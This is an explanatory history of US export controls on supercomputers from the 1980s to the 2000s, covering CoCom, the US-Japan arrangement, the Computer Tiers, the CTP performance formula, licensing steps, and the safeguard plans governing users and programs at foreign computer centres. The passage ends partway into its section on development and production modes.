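# Supercomputer export safeguard plans and controls on foreign users in the 1980s and 1990s

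## Why the United States put conditions on the use of exported supercomputers

A supercomputer safeguard plan was a signed commitment by the user of an exported supercomputer to restrict who could use the machine and for what, and to keep records of that use. From the mid-1980s the United States required such commitments from many foreign buyers before it would license a sale. At first officials worried less about the buyer than about a visitor or remote user, above all a scientist from a Communist country, running military calculations on a machine that a friendly country had bought for ordinary research. After the Cold War they focused more on states that might be building nuclear weapons and missiles, and on countries on the US list of supporters of terrorism. Exports of AI chips now raise a similar problem, since the government that licenses a sale has much less control over how the hardware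 is used once it is abroad.

### The machines and their military uses

In the 1980s, supercomputers were far faster than all other computers at scientific calculation. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense, describes the class by its speed relative to other computers of the day, its small production runs and its price, which could reach tens of millions of dollars. Fewer than 150 were installed worldwide, according to *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (Sanger, 1985), a New York Times report. A supercomputer could solve in a day problems that took the largest conventional computers months or years.

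Only American firms sold supercomputers until the early 1980s. Cray Research introduced the first ones in the mid-1970s, and Japanese companies then learned to build comparable machines, according to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998). The US State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers since declassified, calls Japan the only other manufacturer. It counts 109 supercomputers of US origin outside the Defense Department, 65 of them in the United States. The other 44 were abroad, few enough for officials to know each one. The machines were also large and needed prolonged support from the maker, which made them hard to acquire or run in secret (Johnston 1998).

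The same State Department papers list the uses that worried officials: the design and testing of nuclear weapons, anti-submarine warfare, and the Strategic Defense Initiative (President Reagan's missile defence programme), with its directed-energy weapons. Code-breaking was also a concern. President George H. W. Bush named it in a 1992 message to Congress cited by Goodman and colleagues, who count it with nuclear weapons among the traditional grounds for the controls. All these tasks require a very large amount of arithmetic. A weapon designer can simulate a device instead of exploding it. A navy hunting submarines must pick out a faint sound in a noisy sea, and a code-breaker may have to try an enormous number of possible keys.

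Speed alone did not give a country these abilities. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, observe that the designers of the first atomic weapons worked with slide rules, and that useful simulations of nuclear explosions depend on data and program codes obtained partly from real tests. Few countries had such data. A country that did could use a fast computer to reduce or replace further tests, which would help to hide its progress. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was likely to gain the most from a supercomputer, because it had tested many weapons and, as the experts Sanger consulted generally agreed, had no supercomputer of its own. It was also the country that American officials least wanted to have one.

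Goodman and colleagues say the case for controls depends on three premises: some important security problems require a supercomputer, some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to exploit one, and the machines have features that make them practical to control. They think a strong argument can be made that all three held during the Cold War, and they found few examples of countries of concern covertly obtaining and using a Western supercomputer in that period.

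### Licences, CoCom and the agencies

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. Before 1940 the United States had no legal means of controlling peacetime exports of militarily significant goods, according to the National Academies. By the 1980s the Commerce Department controlled exports of goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In principle all exports required a licence, according to Benjamin Flowe's law-review overview of the rules for computers. For most goods, the regulations themselves granted a "general licence" to anyone whose shipment fitted a published description, so the exporter did not have to apply. Otherwise the exporter had to apply for a "validated licence", which officials could refuse or could grant with conditions, such as a safeguard plan.

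The United States coordinated its controls with allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which dated from 1949. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984) lists its members as the United States, 13 other NATO members, and Japan. The members kept a common list of controlled goods and technology, and McLoughlin and Fergusson note that they could block exports from one another's territory. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984) reports that most members' national laws did not mention CoCom and that its Paris headquarters had neither a nameplate nor a telephone directory entry.

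CoCom controlled trade with Communist countries, so the United States relied on its own law to control sales to buyers such as a university in Sweden or France. Flowe lists three grounds for controls under the EAR: national security, foreign policy and nuclear non-proliferation. Foreign policy controls were the broadest for supercomputers. As late as February 1994, *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce bureau that issued the licences, applied them to supercomputers for every destination except Japan. An American manufacturer therefore needed a licence even to sell to a close ally, and the government could attach conditions to that licence.

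Four departments shared the work of controlling supercomputer exports. Commerce licensed the exports and, according to Johnston, also headed the Supercomputer Interagency Working Group, which negotiated the details with manufacturers. The State Department chaired the senior interagency group that settled policy on strategic technology transfers. Defense pressed for strict limits, and its deputy assistant secretary Stephen Bryen directed its efforts to regulate the flow of advanced technology abroad. The Energy Department, which is responsible for the US nuclear weapons laboratories, helped conceive and negotiate the agreement with Japan.

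After the CoCom members revised their computer rules in 1984, U.S. officials disagreed about what had been decided. Defense officials spoke of a "red line", a processing rate above which no member could in effect sell a mainframe to the Soviet bloc. One Commerce official quoted in the press report *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* denied that the line existed and said the negotiators had rejected it. Other Commerce officials conceded that there was one in practice.

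### Why a ban on sales was not enough

A ban on selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union kept the hardware out of Soviet hands, but it did not stop a Soviet scientist from running a program on a supercomputer in another country and taking the results home. Bryen told Sanger that if the United States refused to sell the machines but let Soviet users work on them in America, it would "have lost the whole export-control battle in one swoop".

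The same reasoning applied to machines that American firms had sold to third countries. The State Department papers set out three aims for the restrictions. The first was to keep supercomputers out of the countries that CoCom targeted. The second was to keep citizens of those countries, the "proscribed nationals", away from the technology for making supercomputers. The third was to prevent them from learning about that technology by working on a Western machine, or from using one for military or intelligence work that they could not do on a less powerful computer. An ordinary export ban served the first aim and much of the second, but the third required someone to monitor the machine for as long as it ran.

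It is unclear how much military work foreign visitors had done on Western supercomputers. According to the papers, scientists from proscribed countries had received hundreds of hours on machines in the United States because no policy prohibited it. The papers attribute to "some" the view that this was enough time for work of immediate military or intelligence value, but they cite no case in which anyone had done such work. The argument for conditions rested on the opportunity for such work and on the belief that Soviet military researchers and intelligence services were seeking access to the machines.

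The officials also thought that proscribed nationals were unlikely to run direct military or intelligence work on an American machine if they had reason to think someone was monitoring it, because someone reading a program could learn a good deal about its author's interests. They saw the danger in cases where a scientist needed a supercomputer for work of great military importance and ran little risk of detection. On this view, a log of users and programs was useful even if nobody caught an offender, because it made misuse riskier. It also follows that the safeguards were worth little at a computer centre whose staff did not keep the log or could not understand it.

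Refusing all foreign sales would have been a more reliable safeguard. But the White House stated in 1991 that most US supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan, so a refusal would have mainly affected allies, and Japanese manufacturers could have taken over much of the lost business. A conditional licence let the sale go ahead and made the customer responsible for keeping certain people off the machine. However, a buyer who disliked the American conditions could ask a Japanese firm for a machine without them.

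### The secret arrangement with Japan

On 16 March 1984 the senior interagency group decided to seek an agreement with Japan to stop proscribed nationals from acquiring, using or gaining access to supercomputer technology. According to the State Department papers, it did so because restrictions on American machines would achieve little if the same people could run their programs on computers elsewhere.

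The timing was favourable for an arrangement with Japan. In the preceding year, according to the CIA's *Japan* (1983), the Japanese government had expelled Soviet officials for trying to acquire technology illegally, tightened its restrictions on Soviet visitors and put more people and money into enforcing export controls. The CIA also warned that Japanese firms, and the trade ministry that spoke for them, were watching how strictly other allies behaved, and that Tokyo would find it hard to continue if the firms concluded that the controls were damaging them in world markets. An arrangement that bound both supplier countries to similar terms partly met that concern.

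In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to make their foreign sales of supercomputers subject to a clause that State Department papers give as "no access for COCOM proscribed nationals". The clause covered citizens of China as well as those of the Soviet bloc, although American relations with China were improving and officials expected to reconsider that point. Japan also applied the policy at home. Under Secretary of State William Schneider told his colleagues that Japan had refused three dozen visa applications on these grounds by August 1985. The United States had no equivalent rule for its own computer centres at the time. Japanese negotiators raised this gap, and it led to a dispute with American universities in 1985.

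A footnote in the 1985 papers says that the arrangement's existence was not generally known and that officials should treat it as classified. The same passage says the regime was in place with West Germany as well as Japan. West Germany presumably took part as a country that bought the machines and enforced the conditions, since the papers name Japan as the only other manufacturer. Later accounts by Goodman and colleagues and by Johnston, however, describe the arrangement as purely US-Japanese.

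The two governments kept much of the system secret for its first seven years. Goodman and colleagues report that the governments coordinated exports of about ten of the fastest computers, which they listed by name. The United States published no regulations for this. Commerce dealt informally with the few American manufacturers, told them which machines counted as supercomputers and settled the safeguards for each sale. Johnston calls this whole 1984 system the "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan", but the term more often means the undertaking that an individual user signed.

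While there were only a few supercomputers and a few firms selling them, informal rules let officials fit the conditions to each customer without telling the Soviet Union what they were guarding against. But manufacturers could not read the rules that governed their sales, and they came to regard the licensing decisions as arbitrary. They also complained that Japan enforced the guidelines less strictly and that Japanese firms were selling in markets closed to Americans. Outsiders could not test that complaint without published terms, and it came from companies with an interest in looser controls. Congress pushed for more openness in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, and that December the Commerce Department published its first proposed definition of a supercomputer.

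### The 1991 arrangement

By late 1990 the agreement between the United States and Japan needed revising. Several European firms seemed ready to enter the market, and the agreement did not bind them. The Soviet threat was receding, and American concern was shifting to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of missiles. In November 1990 President Bush called for better multilateral controls on fast computers, and the discovery of secret Iraqi weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War strengthened the case for them.

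American and Japanese officials negotiated supercomputer export controls from March to 6 June 1991, and the White House announced the result the next day. Fitzwater (1991) justified the controls in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* by the danger that supercomputers would help develop nuclear weapons and missiles. Sales to countries that posed a security or proliferation concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would carry strict safeguards, and the two governments would consult each other before each of these sales. Goodman and colleagues add that each side had 30 days to review the other's licence applications, and that a common performance limit replaced the list of named machines.

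The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* listed the new restrictions:

- constant monitoring of the computer by security personnel;
- inspection of programs and software, with audits of the computer's activity;
- limits on which individuals could have access;
- limits on the types of program that users could run.

The newspaper reported tighter controls, while Fitzwater also promised simpler procedures for many trading partners. Both accounts were accurate, because the arrangement sorted customers by risk. Commerce published the categories in May 1992, and Goodman and colleagues describe five levels of safeguard. Trade between the two supplier countries was not controlled, and major allies such as Britain and France faced minimal requirements. A larger group, which included South Korea and Sweden, had to have a safeguard plan. Other buyers needed both a plan and a certification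 from their own government. Countries such as Iran faced all the requirements, and officials would generally refuse the licence anyway.

The aims stated in State Department papers from the time of the 1984 agreement all concern CoCom's proscribed countries and their citizens. They do not support McLoughlin and Fergusson's description of even that agreement as an attempt to control supercomputers for non-proliferation purposes. Proliferation became the leading public justification for the controls in 1991, and the government reused the tools that officials had devised to keep Soviet scientists off Western machines. This made the task harder in one respect, because the original clause mainly required a computer centre to check a user's citizenship, whereas in a country with a suspected weapons programme the customer's own staff might be the people to watch.

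### The end of CoCom and the four Computer Tiers

CoCom ended in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to control. Negotiations on its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, concluded in July 1996. The new arrangement was much weaker, because members consult and report certain sales to each other, but each decides what to license and none can block another's exports. The agreement with Japan outlived CoCom. The Bureau of Export Administration's rule of February 1994 refers to negotiations with "our partner in the supercomputer regime". The rule raised the performance limit. Once foreign buyers' computers became eligible for a general licence, it also released the buyers from the conditions they had accepted.

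President Clinton announced a broader reform on 6 October 1995, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put it into effect on 22 January 1996. The regulations now rested on the president's emergency economic powers because the Export Administration Act had expired in August 1994. The rule removed the word "supercomputer" from the regulations and placed every country in one of four Computer Tiers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the criteria were a country's adherence to non-proliferation agreements, its relations with the United States and the risk that it would divert the machine or pass it on. The limits for the tiers were based on a computer's calculated speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and they rose in later years.

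| Computer Tier | Main countries in 1996 | When an exporter needed a validated licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Turkey, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | Never, whatever the speed |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, much of South-East Asia, South Africa, Poland, Hungary, the Czech and Slovak Republics, Slovenia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, Vietnam, the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, the Maghreb, the rest of Eastern Europe | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users and uses; above 7,000 MTOPS for everyone |
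| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Rules varied by country, under a general policy of denial |

The third tier contained the hardest cases and the most complicated rule. In the bureau's example, a firm could ship a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation to a civilian customer in India under a general licence, but needed a validated licence if the customer was military. The exporter had to make the initial decision about whether a customer was civilian or military, because a civilian sale at that speed required no application to Washington.

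The reform also narrowed the reach of safeguard plans. Under the 1984 arrangement, every exported supercomputer was to carry a ban on proscribed nationals, even in an allied country. From 1996, an exporter could send a computer of any speed to Germany or Britain without applying for a licence, though resale rules still applied and the exporter had to keep records. Officials could still choose safeguard conditions from a list when they granted a validated licence. In practice, these conditions could apply only to the faster machines going to the second and third tiers and to any rare exports approved for the fourth.

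In 1998, the Commerce Department still presented the controls as a way to prevent unauthorised use. Its account of the policy that year, *High Performance Computers*, also cites the need for cooperation consistent with the US-Japan agreement, first made fourteen years earlier. Summaries of the regime do not always agree on its dates. McLoughlin and Fergusson date the agreement's revisions to 1986, 1990 and 1994, and Clinton's announcement to 5 October 1995. The dates below follow the official texts where they exist.

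| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1949 | The United States and its allies establish CoCom |
| 16 March 1984 | A US interagency group decides to seek Japan's agreement on access to supercomputers |
| 1984 | The United States and Japan agree, in secret, to bar proscribed nationals from exported machines |
| December 1988 | Commerce publishes its first proposed definition of a supercomputer |
| 6–7 June 1991 | The two governments conclude a revised arrangement, and the White House announces it |
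| May 1992 | Commerce publishes five levels of safeguard, according to destination |
| 1994 | CoCom ends |
| 6 October 1995 | President Clinton announces a reform of computer export controls |
| 22 January 1996 | The four Computer Tiers take effect, and the EAR drop the term "supercomputer" |
| July 1996 | Negotiators complete the Wassenaar Arrangement |

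## Applying for a licence: measuring the computer, assessing the buyer, signing the plan

Under the rules of January 1996, exporters first worked out for themselves whether a sale needed a licence. If it did, officials reviewed the application, chose the safeguards and withheld the licence until the buyer had signed a plan accepting them. Exporters followed much the same steps over the next decade, although the performance limits rose steeply and the Bureau of Export Administration became the Bureau of Industry and Security.

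### Calculating the computer's speed

The limits were set in terms of a computer's Composite Theoretical Performance, or CTP, which an exporter calculated from the machine's design instead of timing it on a real program. The result was an upper limit that real programs seldom reached. Commerce used CTP from August 1991 until April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a manual for the measure that replaced it. In the bureau's view, a rating for export control had to be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and it had to produce a single number for each computer. A timed test would have depended on software, since careful tuning could double the speed of some programs.

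A technical note to Category 4 of the control list, the category for computers, gives the formula. In the 2001 text of the Export Administration Regulations, the calculation starts from the "computing element", typically the arithmetic unit of a processor, and has three stages:

1. Find each element's effective calculating rate, R. For floating-point arithmetic, the kind that most scientific programs use, R is 1 divided by the time in microseconds that the element takes for an addition or a multiplication, whichever is quicker. An element that does only fixed-point arithmetic, in effect with whole numbers, normally gets a third of its rate of addition.
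2. Adjust R for word length (WL), the number of bits in the numbers the element works on. The adjustment is L = 1/3 + WL/96. The product R × L is the element's theoretical performance, TP, in MTOPS.
3. Combine the elements, starting with the fastest: CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ. The coefficients, C, depend on how closely the hardware ties the elements together.

Suppose a computer has sixteen 64-bit processors that share one memory, and each processor completes a floating-point operation every 2.5 nanoseconds, or 0.0025 microseconds. R is then 400. L is 1/3 + 64/96, which equals 1, so TP is also 400 MTOPS. (For a 32-bit processor of the same speed, L would be 2/3 and TP about 267.) When elements share memory, the coefficient is 0.75 for every element after the first, which gives:

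CTP = 400 + (15 × 0.75 × 400) = 4,900 MTOPS

A simple sum would have given 6,400. The note does not explain the reduction, which presumably allows for the time processors spend waiting for one another or for memory.

The discount was larger for big machines in which each processor had its own memory and exchanged data with the others over special channels. The coefficient was 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. Channels slower than 20 megabytes per second reduced it further, except for the second to twelfth processors if those processors were rated above 50 MTOPS. With channels at least that fast, a machine with 1,024 of the processors in the example would rate 144,100 MTOPS, just over a third of the simple sum.

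Under the formula, exporters did not combine the ratings of computers linked only by a local area network. Sixteen workstations on an office network, each with one of the processors used in the 4,900-MTOPS machine, therefore counted as sixteen separate computers of 400 MTOPS.

An exporter could easily miscount the elements. Under the note, a unit that performed an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle counted as two computing elements. The CTP of 4,900 in the example assumes that each of the sixteen processors is a single element. If each counted as two, the computer would have 32 elements of 400 MTOPS each and a CTP of 9,700. If the manufacturer's own manual or brochure claimed that the processors ran in parallel, the exporter had to assume that they did, even if the manufacturer argued that they rarely ran at the same time. An exporter who counted processors that only ran disk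 drives or displays would overstate the rating and might apply for a licence that the sale did not need.

These rules grew harder to apply as chips became more complex. By 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that a CTP calculation sometimes required proprietary details of the design, and that experts could disagree about the result even with those details. This was one reason for the change that year to a simpler measure, Adjusted Peak Performance. A firm that resold other companies' computers probably found it harder than the manufacturer to get the figure right. An exporter in doubt could ask the bureau to classify the machine, or to advise whether a particular sale needed a licence and was likely to get one. But under the Export Administration Regulations, a favourable answer did not oblige the bureau to issue the licence.

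### Comparing the result with the limit for the destination

At 4,900 MTOPS, the computer in the example needed no validated licence for Tier 1 or Tier 2. In Tier 3, it fell between the limits of 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, so a military buyer needed a licence but a civilian buyer did not. In Tier 4, it was far above the 6 MTOPS at which exports to Syria and Sudan required a licence.

The table applies the formula and the 1996 limits to several arrangements of the same 64-bit element. It covers only the computer limits. Separate rules on nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes could require a licence even for a machine below those limits.

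| Arrangement of 400-MTOPS elements | CTP in MTOPS | Civilian buyer in Tier 3 | Military buyer in Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen workstations on an office network | 400 each | No application | No application |
| Six elements sharing memory | 1,900 | No application | No application |
| Sixteen elements sharing memory | 4,900 | No application | Licence needed |
| Twenty-three elements sharing memory | 7,000 | No application | Licence needed |
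| Twenty-four elements sharing memory | 7,300 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Thirty-two elements sharing memory (sixteen processors that add and multiply at once) | 9,700 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

Misjudging the customer could matter as much as miscalculating the computer's performance. The Bureau of Export Administration barred exporters from using the general licence for "known" military and weapons-related customers. It also forbade the first buyer to pass the computer on to such a customer without permission. Because the rule applied to "known" customers, it relied heavily on the exporter's diligence, since a seller who asked few questions would learn little about the buyer.

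Congress later used the National Defense Authorization Act to require exporters to notify Commerce before they shipped certain faster computers to Tier 3 without a licence. After receiving a notice, officials could require a licence. The notification requirement ended on 20 March 2001.

### Additions to a machine the customer already had

An upgrade could also take a computer over a limit after delivery. If the civilian buyer in the example added seven processors, for a total of twenty-three, the machine would reach exactly 7,000 MTOPS, which the 1996 limit allowed, but an eighth would take it over. The 1996 rule therefore withdrew the general licence from any item that the exporter knew would raise a computer above the limit.

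The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, in the version used in 2004, gives the example of a customer who has a 69,000 MTOPS system and wants to add 140,000. The exporter must put 209,000 on the application, because officials assess the final configuration and not the new shipment. The control level was by then 190,000 MTOPS, up from 28,000, according to the bureau's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Without the aggregation rule, a customer could have exceeded that level by buying the computer in two parts that each fell below it.

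The bureau warned in the same guidance that the combined rating is not always a simple sum. The difference could decide whether the exporter needed a licence. Suppose the two systems in Commerce's example did not share memory, fast special-purpose channels linked them, and the larger one contained 40 computing elements. Under the coefficients in the 2001 note, the smaller system would count at 0.60 of its rating. The total would be 140,000 + (0.60 × 69,000), or 181,400 MTOPS, which is below the control level. An exporter who added the two ratings without checking the connection would have applied for a licence it did not need.

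The bureau also wanted the old system's type, CTP, clock speed and number of processors. A manufacturer upgrading its own machine could supply these easily, but a new supplier had to get them from the customer, who might not have kept them or might not want to share them. An application covering several systems needed a separate item appendix for each, which gave the exporter more chances to leave something out.

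### Judging the end user

For military and weapons-related customers in Tier 3, officials decided case by case. The Bureau of Export Administration published four criteria in 1996:

- the presence and activities of countries and end users that raised security or proliferation concerns, and the importing government's relations with them;
- whether the ultimate consignee, the organisation that would finally receive the computer, took part in or supported activities of national security concern or the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles;
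- how far the importing country was itself involved in spreading such weapons;
- who the end user was, and whether it would use the computer for one purpose or several.

Many of these criteria concern the importing country rather than the customer. A laboratory with a clean record could be refused a computer because of its government's missile programme or allies, whatever the laboratory promised. The bureau did not say how much weight each criterion carried, so an exporter could not predict the result from the text alone.

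The rule also leaves open whether having a single purpose counted for or against the buyer. A machine used only to forecast the weather is presumably easier to supervise, because any other program would stand out, whereas a university runs programs for many departments, and a physicist's legitimate work may resemble weapons research. Officials seem to have shared this view, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2004 guidance told exporters to expect closer scrutiny of universities and research institutions as well as military end users, especially if people at other sites could run their own programs on the machine. The exporter had to declare these remote users in the application.

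In 1996 the bureau offered a reduced set of safeguards to buyers who would use the computer solely for financial services, insurance, reservations, point-of-sale systems, marketing mailing lists, or stock control for shops and wholesalers. Eligibility depended on how the computer would be used, so a bank that also wanted to do engineering calculations on it would not have qualified.

Computers also went through a nuclear review. Under *Part 742* of the 2001 version of the Export Administration Regulations, officials considered whether the computer suited the stated use and whether that use suited the customer. They could reject a truthful application if it requested a very fast machine for modest work. Officials also looked for earlier refusals, diversions and clandestine purchases by anyone involved in the sale. They considered whether the importing country belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation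 Treaty and whether international inspectors had access to all its nuclear facilities.

Under the regulations in force by 2001, officials began with a presumption of refusal when an exporter applied to send a computer above 6,500 MTOPS to the Indian and Pakistani organisations that the government had put on its Entity List for nuclear, missile or military work. The list spared exporters some investigation, because they could look up a customer's name. For China, the general policy was to approve applications, even for some military users, but officials reviewed for longer, or refused, items that would contribute directly and significantly to nuclear weapons, anti-submarine warfare, intelligence gathering and several other military capabilities.

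Most other applications were likely to be approved. The 1996 rule stated that the bureau would generally grant licences for Tier 2 and for Tier 3 customers with no military or weapons connection. The criteria therefore mattered most in classifying the customer. An exporter who described a military research institute as a civilian university misdirected the whole review, whether deliberately or because the institute did both military and civilian work.

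### Chinese end-user certificates and other supporting documents

An application also needed documents from the buyer's side, and the rules for China caused particular trouble. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security required an end-user certificate from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation for all licensed exports of high-performance computers to China. The ministry did not issue certificates for companies that were not legal entities under Chinese law. For those customers, the exporter instead supplied form BIS-711, a statement signed by the buyer. Exporters therefore had to establish a customer's legal status early, or risk waiting for a certificate the ministry would not issue.

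Ministry officials told the bureau that they could work faster if the applicant or end user gave them all the relevant information at the start. The bureau passed this advice to exporters and asked them to brief their customers. The timing of an American licence therefore depended partly on how well a Chinese customer dealt with its own government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Support Document Requirements for HPC License Import Certificates & BIS-711 Forms* lists China, Bulgaria, India, Romania and Slovakia as countries where even a government agency needed an import certificate or an official end-use certificate. After the 1996 reform, exporters no longer had to send these documents to Washington with every application for the fastest computers, and could generally keep them on file. The certificate was separate from the safeguard plan, and a sale to a Chinese university might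 well have needed both.

### The review in Washington

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computers (HPC) License Processing* describes how an application typically moved through the later procedure. A licensing officer had nine days to examine it. If it was complete, the officer sent it to the other agencies with an analysis, and they had 30 calendar days to respond. If they disagreed, the officer had five days to resolve the disagreement before it went to an interagency Operating Committee.

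If information was missing, the officer telephoned the applicant and put the application on hold for ten days, which paused the time limit. If the applicant neither answered nor explained the delay, the officer returned the application "without action", and the exporter had to start again. The other agencies could also ask questions during their review, which could add another ten-day hold. A complete application on which the agencies agreed could get through the review within 39 days.

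The agencies could recommend either approval with conditions or rejection, and they rejected few applications. This does not show that the review was lenient, because exporters who expected a refusal had little reason to apply, and applications returned without action did not count as rejections. The two options also suggest that the agencies treated conditions as a normal part of any approval.

Once the agencies had agreed, the officer told the exporter which safeguards the licence would require. The application then went on hold again until the end user had signed the plan.

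### Who signed the plan

The exporter applied for the licence, but the buyer had to sign the safeguard plan because it contained the buyer's promises. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* shows the form that Commerce expected in later years. The end user prepared the plan on its official letterhead, giving its name and address, the computer system and the intended use. One of its officials then signed the plan and printed their name and position. The sample uses a fictional company in Atlantis that wants a sixteen-processor server for underwater weather forecasting.

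Besides accepting the restrictions on use, the organisation promised not to upgrade the computer or combine it with another without the bureau's approval. This supported the aggregation rule by also binding the customer, who knew what an addition was for even if the exporter did not.

In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that about 90% of Tier 3 licences carried the standard plan. It therefore encouraged exporters to get the customer's signature before the review finished, or even before they applied. If the agencies asked for nothing more, the application avoided the last hold. If they wanted extra safeguards, the end user had to sign an addendum. Signing early was likely to save time for most exporters, though probably not on sales that were already slow, such as those to military users or with many remote sites.

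An exporter who waited for the review to end before sending the plan abroad risked having the application returned without action. The bureau could do this after 30 days without a signed plan or a valid reason for the delay, even though every agency had approved the sale. An exporter who kept in touch and could explain the problem might get more time.

The standard text also contained an outdated reference. It allowed lighter restrictions for commercial users "as described in Supplement 3 to Part 742" of the regulations, but an amendment of April 2006 had removed that supplement, according to a note printed above the plan in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. A bank that signed this version agreed to a condition whose terms were no longer in the current regulations.

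### Certification by the buyer's government

Some plans also needed certification by the buyer's government. In 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration described every safeguard plan as signed by the ultimate consignee and certified by the importing country's export control authorities. By 2001, under the Export Administration Regulations, the bureau asked for a government's certification only "in appropriate cases". According to the 2004 guidance, Commerce would most likely want it for a military end user or a university in Tier 3, or when the computer's CTP was particularly high. Most commercial customers needed only their own signature.

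In the wording prescribed in 1996, the foreign government certified that the buyer "has declared" that it would use the computer only for the stated purposes and would follow the safeguards. The government also promised to tell the United States about any evidence, such as a change of ownership, that might affect the safeguards. It did not guarantee that the buyer was telling the truth or promise to inspect the machine, although American officials could ask for further assurances in particular cases.

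Such a certificate was still useful when the risk was that the buyer would misuse the computer. It meant that the foreign government knew the conditions and that American officials had someone to approach if the buyer broke them. It was weaker evidence if the government itself wanted the computer for a secret weapons programme, because the agency that certified the plan served the same state as the laboratory that signed it. Even then, a false certificate would have embarrassed the government that issued it, which may have been some deterrent.

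The exporter's role depended on the type of plan. If only the end user had to certify it, the exporter could help to prepare the document and deliver it to the bureau. If a government had to certify it, the Bureau of Industry and Security barred the exporter from handling the plan at all, and the document took this route:

1. The end user signed the plan and delivered it to the responsible agency of its own government.
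2. The agency certified the plan and gave it to an official at the US embassy, usually a Foreign Commercial Service officer or an economic officer.
3. The embassy forwarded it to the licensing officer in Washington.

The guidance does not explain the ban. The most likely reason is that the exporter had the strongest commercial interest in a quick approval, and so should not have been the one to deliver proof of a foreign government's consent. When the agency sent the plan directly to the embassy, the exporter had no chance to alter it or supply a false certificate, and American diplomats could confirm that the agency existed and had the authority to certify.

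This slowed the procedure and left the exporter with little control over it. The end user might take the plan to the wrong ministry, or the right ministry might never have seen such a plan. The bureau let exporters help by finding out which agency had the authority to certify, explaining the process to its officials and contacting the commercial officers at the embassy. Exporters could not collect the finished document, however urgent the sale, and the licence stayed on hold until it arrived.

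Once the licensing officer had the signed plan, any government certification and the other supporting documents, the file went to the division director for final review. The exporter received the licence only after the director approved it.

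## Controlling users and programs inside the computer centre

Once the computer was running, the buyer had to carry out the safeguard plan every day. Section 776.10(h) of the January 1996 rule lists 36 possible conditions. The Bureau of Export Administration chose among them for each licence, so probably few buyers faced all 36. Under the full list, the buyer's own staff guarded the machine and the American exporter supervised them.

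### Security staff and the exporter's representatives

The buyer posted security personnel at the centre. They opened accounts, issued passwords, kept and inspected a daily log of use, and randomly sampled users' data. They also decided whether each user was acceptable under the licence. They could inspect any program before it ran, suspend a run in progress and examine its output.

The exporter had to station representatives at the centre or keep them readily available. They guided the security staff and were present for the most sensitive tasks, including opening accounts and approving programs. Their presence made it hard for a centre employee to open an account for someone the licence excluded.

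The exporter's representatives had a reason to overlook small breaches, because their company wanted to keep its customer. But the exporter had to report any information about a possible violation to the bureau immediately, and after a violation it could lose its licence or be stopped from shipping more spare parts. The buyer reported its suspicions to the exporter and to its own government, so the exporter's staff were the only people inside the centre with a direct duty to inform the US government.

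Both groups also wrote monthly reports on how the computer was used and how the safeguards were working. Every quarter an independent consultant audited the same things. The American and foreign export control authorities both had to approve the consultant, and the buyer had to pay. A draft of the regulations in the Federal Register (1995), the US government's official journal, defines the consultant as a private firm in the importing country with experience of auditing computer systems. Neither the buyer nor its government could own or control the firm.

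The bureau could also require several committees. Citizens of the importing country sat on a Steering Committee, which oversaw the centre. A Technical Consultative Committee, with at least one member from the exporter, approved every account and kept the list of users. Universities and other buyers with many kinds of work also needed a peer review group, with an expert from each department that used the machine.

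### Passwords, system software and spare parts

Security staff changed passwords often and at unpredictable intervals, and anyone who misused a password lost access. Only the exporter's representatives knew how to alter the password system.

The representatives also had sole access to the operating system's source code, the form of a program that people can read and edit. The operating system managed the computer, checked passwords, enforced limits on use and wrote the logs. Without this restriction, the centre's other electronic safeguards would have depended on the honesty of its programmers, who could have rewritten the operating system to remove a run from the logs.

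The exporter carried out all maintenance. It kept as few spare parts as possible at the centre, in an area that only its representatives could enter, and accounted for each one. The rule contains no explanation for this, but spare parts could presumably have helped a buyer to expand the machine or study its construction. Control over repairs also gave the exporter and the American government some leverage, because a buyer that broke the conditions might be unable to get faults repaired.

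The centre kept the computer in one secure building and allowed as few people as possible into the machine room. It needed the bureau's permission to connect the computer to an outside network or place terminals elsewhere.

### Development mode and production mode

The most elaborate condition divided all work on the computer into two modes. The operating system labelled and tracked every job by mode.

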